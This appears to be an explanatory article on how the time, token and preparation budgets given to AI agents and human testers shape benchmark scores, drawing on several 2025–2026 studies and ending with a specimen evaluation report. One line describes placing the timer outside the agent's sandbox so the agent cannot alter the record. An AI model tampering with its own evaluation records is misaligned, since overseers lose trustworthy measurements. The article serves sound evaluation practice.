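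A large budget is not always best for ordinary work. In tests by AISI and the security company Irregular on difficult challenges, the cost per success fell as the budget grew, then rose. Very short runs rarely succeed, and very long runs add the cost of continuing attempts that have already gone wrong. Someone choosing an agent for work would want to know which budget gives the lowest cost per success.

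None of these results measures helper tools. Agents may have used the extra tokens to build such tools, but also to think, check their work or try again.

McFadyen and colleagues score each run by the best answer it has produced so far, so a score curve can't fall even if the agent later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In the runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

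The other is that they read each curve from long runs by recording when each success came. As METR notes, this gives the same curve as separate runs only if the agent's plans don't depend on its budget, and the invoice agent's plans do. METR therefore recommends telling agents and people their budget. In July 2026 it called the size of this effect unclear, but Opus's results on the aircraft task in *OWE-Bench* show that it can be large.

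Separate runs at every limit use a lot of compute. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* takes five runs on each of 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, or up to nearly 27 billion tokens in total. The paper finds that statistical fits to 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens, can already distinguish successive generations of models, but that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model can solve. Short runs may therefore be enough to compare models, but they are a poor basis for ruling out a dangerous ability.

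### Four times as long to write a training task

Scores can rise just as steeply with more time. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing new tasks for training another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each task had to work, differ from existing ones, exercise the same weaknesses as an example task, and be difficult enough that DeepSeek solved it in only one to four of six attempts. With 45 minutes per task, none of the five agents scored above 0.2 out of 1. The best of them, Kimi K3, improved from 0.184 to 0.541 when given 180 minutes.

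The longer runs also used a higher reasoning setting, so Luo and colleagues claim only that the score went up, not that time alone tripled it. More time could plausibly help, because an agent can discover how hard its draft is only by having DeepSeek attempt it, and then it needs time to revise the draft and test it again.

The agents knew their time limit and could check how much was left, but they often planned badly. The transcripts of all five include sessions in which the agent spent most of its time reading DeepSeek's earlier attempts and left the difficulty test for the last few minutes. In others, the agent kept perfecting its own solution to the new task, sometimes until it was too late to save the task. Luo and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, but these sessions show that a low score at 45 minutes can come from too much preparation as well as too little.

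The rise in the score doesn't mean that longer sessions are more efficient:

| Kimi K3's time limit | Score | Average time used | Time per usable task | Cost per usable task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 0.184 | 46 minutes | 244 minutes | $11.88 |
| 180 minutes | 0.541 | 139 minutes | 230 minutes | $12.62 |

About 19% of the short sessions and 60% of the long ones produced a usable task, but the long sessions took three times as long. A company that wants thousands of tasks would get about as many per hour either way, while someone who needs one task from one session would do better with the longer limit. Reporting both the success rate per session and the time per usable task would avoid misleading either of them.

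### When a late answer is worth nothing

On a live clock, an evaluator also has to consider which answers arrive in time. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) simulates a laboratory in which a model decides whether to accept or reject a sample, and the laboratory automatically rejects the sample if the answer is late. The paper compares Claude Haiku 5.5 in a fast mode, which answers directly, with a mode that lets it think first. Accepting a good sample earns about 1 point, accepting a bad one loses about 1, and rejecting a sample earns almost nothing.

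Thinking led by only 0.005 points per decision with a 2.1-second deadline, but by 0.123 with a 60-second deadline. Thinking usually took close to 2.1 seconds, so about half of the answers that used it missed the shorter deadline.

The late answers were also more valuable. In a further test with 1,200 samples, Barazandeh and colleagues recorded the answers once and then applied the 2.1-second deadline to them. When the model was allowed to think, the answers that arrived in time gained an average of 0.05 points compared with rejecting the sample, and the late ones would have gained 0.25. Most of the on-time answers had involved no thinking.

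This breaks a common shortcut, which is to measure speed and quality separately and multiply them. If a share $q$ of the answers arrives in time, and on-time and late answers are worth $v_{\text{on}}$ and $v_{\text{late}}$ on average, the shortcut overstates the value delivered by

$$q(1-q)(v_{\text{late}} - v_{\text{on}}).$$

Here 45% of the thinking answers were on time and the average answer was worth 0.16, so the shortcut predicts 0.073 points per decision, but the true figure was 0.023. Even when Barazandeh and colleagues made the prediction within groups of similar decisions, it was about twice the true value. The same mistake could affect scores for helper tools. If the best scripts take longest to write, multiplying the share of scripts finished in time by the average quality of all scripts will make tool-building look better than it is.

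The best choice of model can also depend on the deadline. In a comparison of Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking delivered the most value with a 2.1-second deadline, while Claude Opus 5.5 with paid faster output did best with deadlines of 4 seconds or more. At its standard speed, Opus delivered 0.047 points by 2.1 seconds, but its answers would have been worth 0.454 if they had all counted.

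The score also depends on when the clock starts. For the 2.1-second and 60-second figures above, the clock started when the software sent its request to the model. In another test, it started when the measurement became available, as it would in a real laboratory. Preparing and spacing out the requests typically took 4.6 seconds, so nearly every answer missed the 2.1-second deadline in both modes.

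The experiment was limited to one-step decisions about simulated samples, and the models thought about each answer but built no tools. In a repeat with 300 new samples, late answers were again worth more, but the ranking of the two modes at 2.1 seconds did not replicate. The result supports scoring the action that takes effect more strongly than it supports either mode.

### What human testers may prepare

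People also prepare, so the result of comparing an agent with a person depends on how much of the person's preparation is timed. METR's note describes an *expenditure horizon*, the largest amount of time or money at which an agent does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. Suppose an agent copies invoices by hand, while a person spends 20 minutes writing a script to do it and then uses the script. The agent stays ahead or level until minute 24, so its horizon is 24 minutes. If the person wrote the script before the clock started, the agent's horizon would fall to almost zero, even though the agent hadn't changed.

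RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, was an early benchmark of this kind. It has seven machine learning research engineering tasks, and human experts get eight hours for each. METR still cites it for a common pattern, in which agents gain quickly from a small budget and people gain more from a large one, but adds that the pattern could change.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined RE-Bench with two other sets of tasks to estimate METR's time horizons. The human testers were skilled professionals who knew the field but not the particular task, so their times included getting to know it. For HCAST, one of the other two sets, 140 people made 563 attempts. According to *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the times from those attempts, their environment and instructions matched the agent's.

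How long a task takes people depends heavily on how well they know the code. When Kwa and colleagues timed people making real changes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. A change that takes a maintainer 10 minutes may take a contractor 50 minutes to 3 hours. An agent that can make the change could therefore be counted as able to do a 10-minute task or a 3-hour one, depending on whose time is used. Agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better, which makes sense because the agents were new to the code too.

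Other time estimates leave out familiarisation. The estimates for fixing software faults in SWE-bench Verified are based on an engineer who has already had a few hours to get to know the code. Estimates can also be too high. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), which covers consulting, banking and legal work, experts estimated that a sample of tasks would take 1.70 hours on average. Colleagues who had neither written nor reviewed those tasks took an average of 1.37 hours.

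More recent benchmarks differ widely in the help they give people. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), people and agents build AI agents for business tasks, and in *StoreBench* (2026), they run an online shop. *ABC-Bench* (2026) has programming challenges in biology, and *K-BrowseComp* (2026) has questions whose answers are hard to find on the Korean web.

| Benchmark | Time for people | What they could use |
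|---|---|---|
| *AppSci-Bench* | About four hours | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the development environment and a check that their work would run |
| *StoreBench* | 12 hours, including breaks | Pages and forms in place of the agents' commands, a history of past actions and saved data |
| *ABC-Bench* | At most five hours per challenge | The internet, but AI only where the instructions allowed it |
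| *K-BrowseComp* | 30 minutes per question | Ordinary search engines and public web pages, but no AI assistants |

In *AppSci-Bench*, the agent also used Opus 4.8 and did worse than the better of two people on most tasks. Those people could use the same model, so their lead shows what a person adds to the model rather than what a person can do alone.

*K-BrowseComp* compared people's answers with those GPT-5.5 had given to the same questions in an earlier run. People had 30 minutes for each attempt, but the evaluators did not rerun the model under that limit. On 44 attempts, people used the full time without finding an answer, and a longer limit might have changed some of those results.

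Repeated attempts also need care, because the score depends on which ones are kept. In *StoreBench*, people completed 36 shifts, and the evaluators kept one for each of the 33 settings. The average score was 0.708, but it would have been 0.656 if they had kept the earliest completed attempt at each setting. One person also supplied ten of the 33 results and could apply lessons from one shop to the next, which an agent can do only if it is allowed to keep notes.

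The tools people bring can matter as much as their skill. In *FactoryBench* (2026), a robotics expert answered 60 questions about industrial machines using any tools except a language model. Because of these tools, the expert scored almost perfectly on the first two levels. Questions at the third level are about what would have happened after a different action, and no comparable tools exist for them. If an agent had to build tools like the expert's during the test, its score would also depend on work the expert didn't have to do.

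A comparison of agents with people should give the cost of both. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why agents now cost more to run. One is that they do longer tasks, which would also cost more with a person. The other is that they spend more relative to a person's cost for the same task, and only this makes them worse value compared with people.

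### A specimen report

The report below uses invented numbers for the invoice agent. It includes the human comparison because *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, who they were, what resources they had and how their test differed from the AI's. The timer runs outside the agent's sandbox, as in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's setup, so that the agent can check the time but can't alter the record.

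Different readers need different scores. Someone with an hour and an unfamiliar folder should expect 40 files. Someone who already has a script for that layout should expect 60, and someone whose invoices all look different should expect 10.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | A folder with more long files than anyone can finish, all in one layout; one point for each file with the correct date and total |
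| Agent | Named versions of the model and harness; a command line but no invoice reader |
| Stated limit | 15, 30 or 60 minutes, in separate runs |
| Enforced limit | Same as the stated limit; the grader scored whatever the agent had saved |
| What the clock counted | Wall-clock time from the first instruction, including thinking, building, testing and waiting |
| Preparation budget | None before the clock started |
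| Carry-over | None; each run began with an empty workspace and memory |
| Work outside the clock | Two days of writing general instructions, with nothing about invoices |
| Number of runs | 20 for each limit and condition |
| Average time used | 12, 30 and 60 minutes; 20 minutes went on the script in the two longer runs and none in the shortest |
| Average score with preparation allowed | 2, 10 and 40 files |
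| Average score with scripts forbidden | 2, 5 and 10 files |
| Average score with a finished script supplied | 15, 30 and 60 files |
| Average score when every file has its own layout | 2, 5 and 10 files, with scripts allowed |
| Comparison with people | Three bookkeepers, new to the files, with spreadsheets but no AI: 2, 5 and 11 files on average. They read the instructions before their clock started, while the agent read them on the clock |
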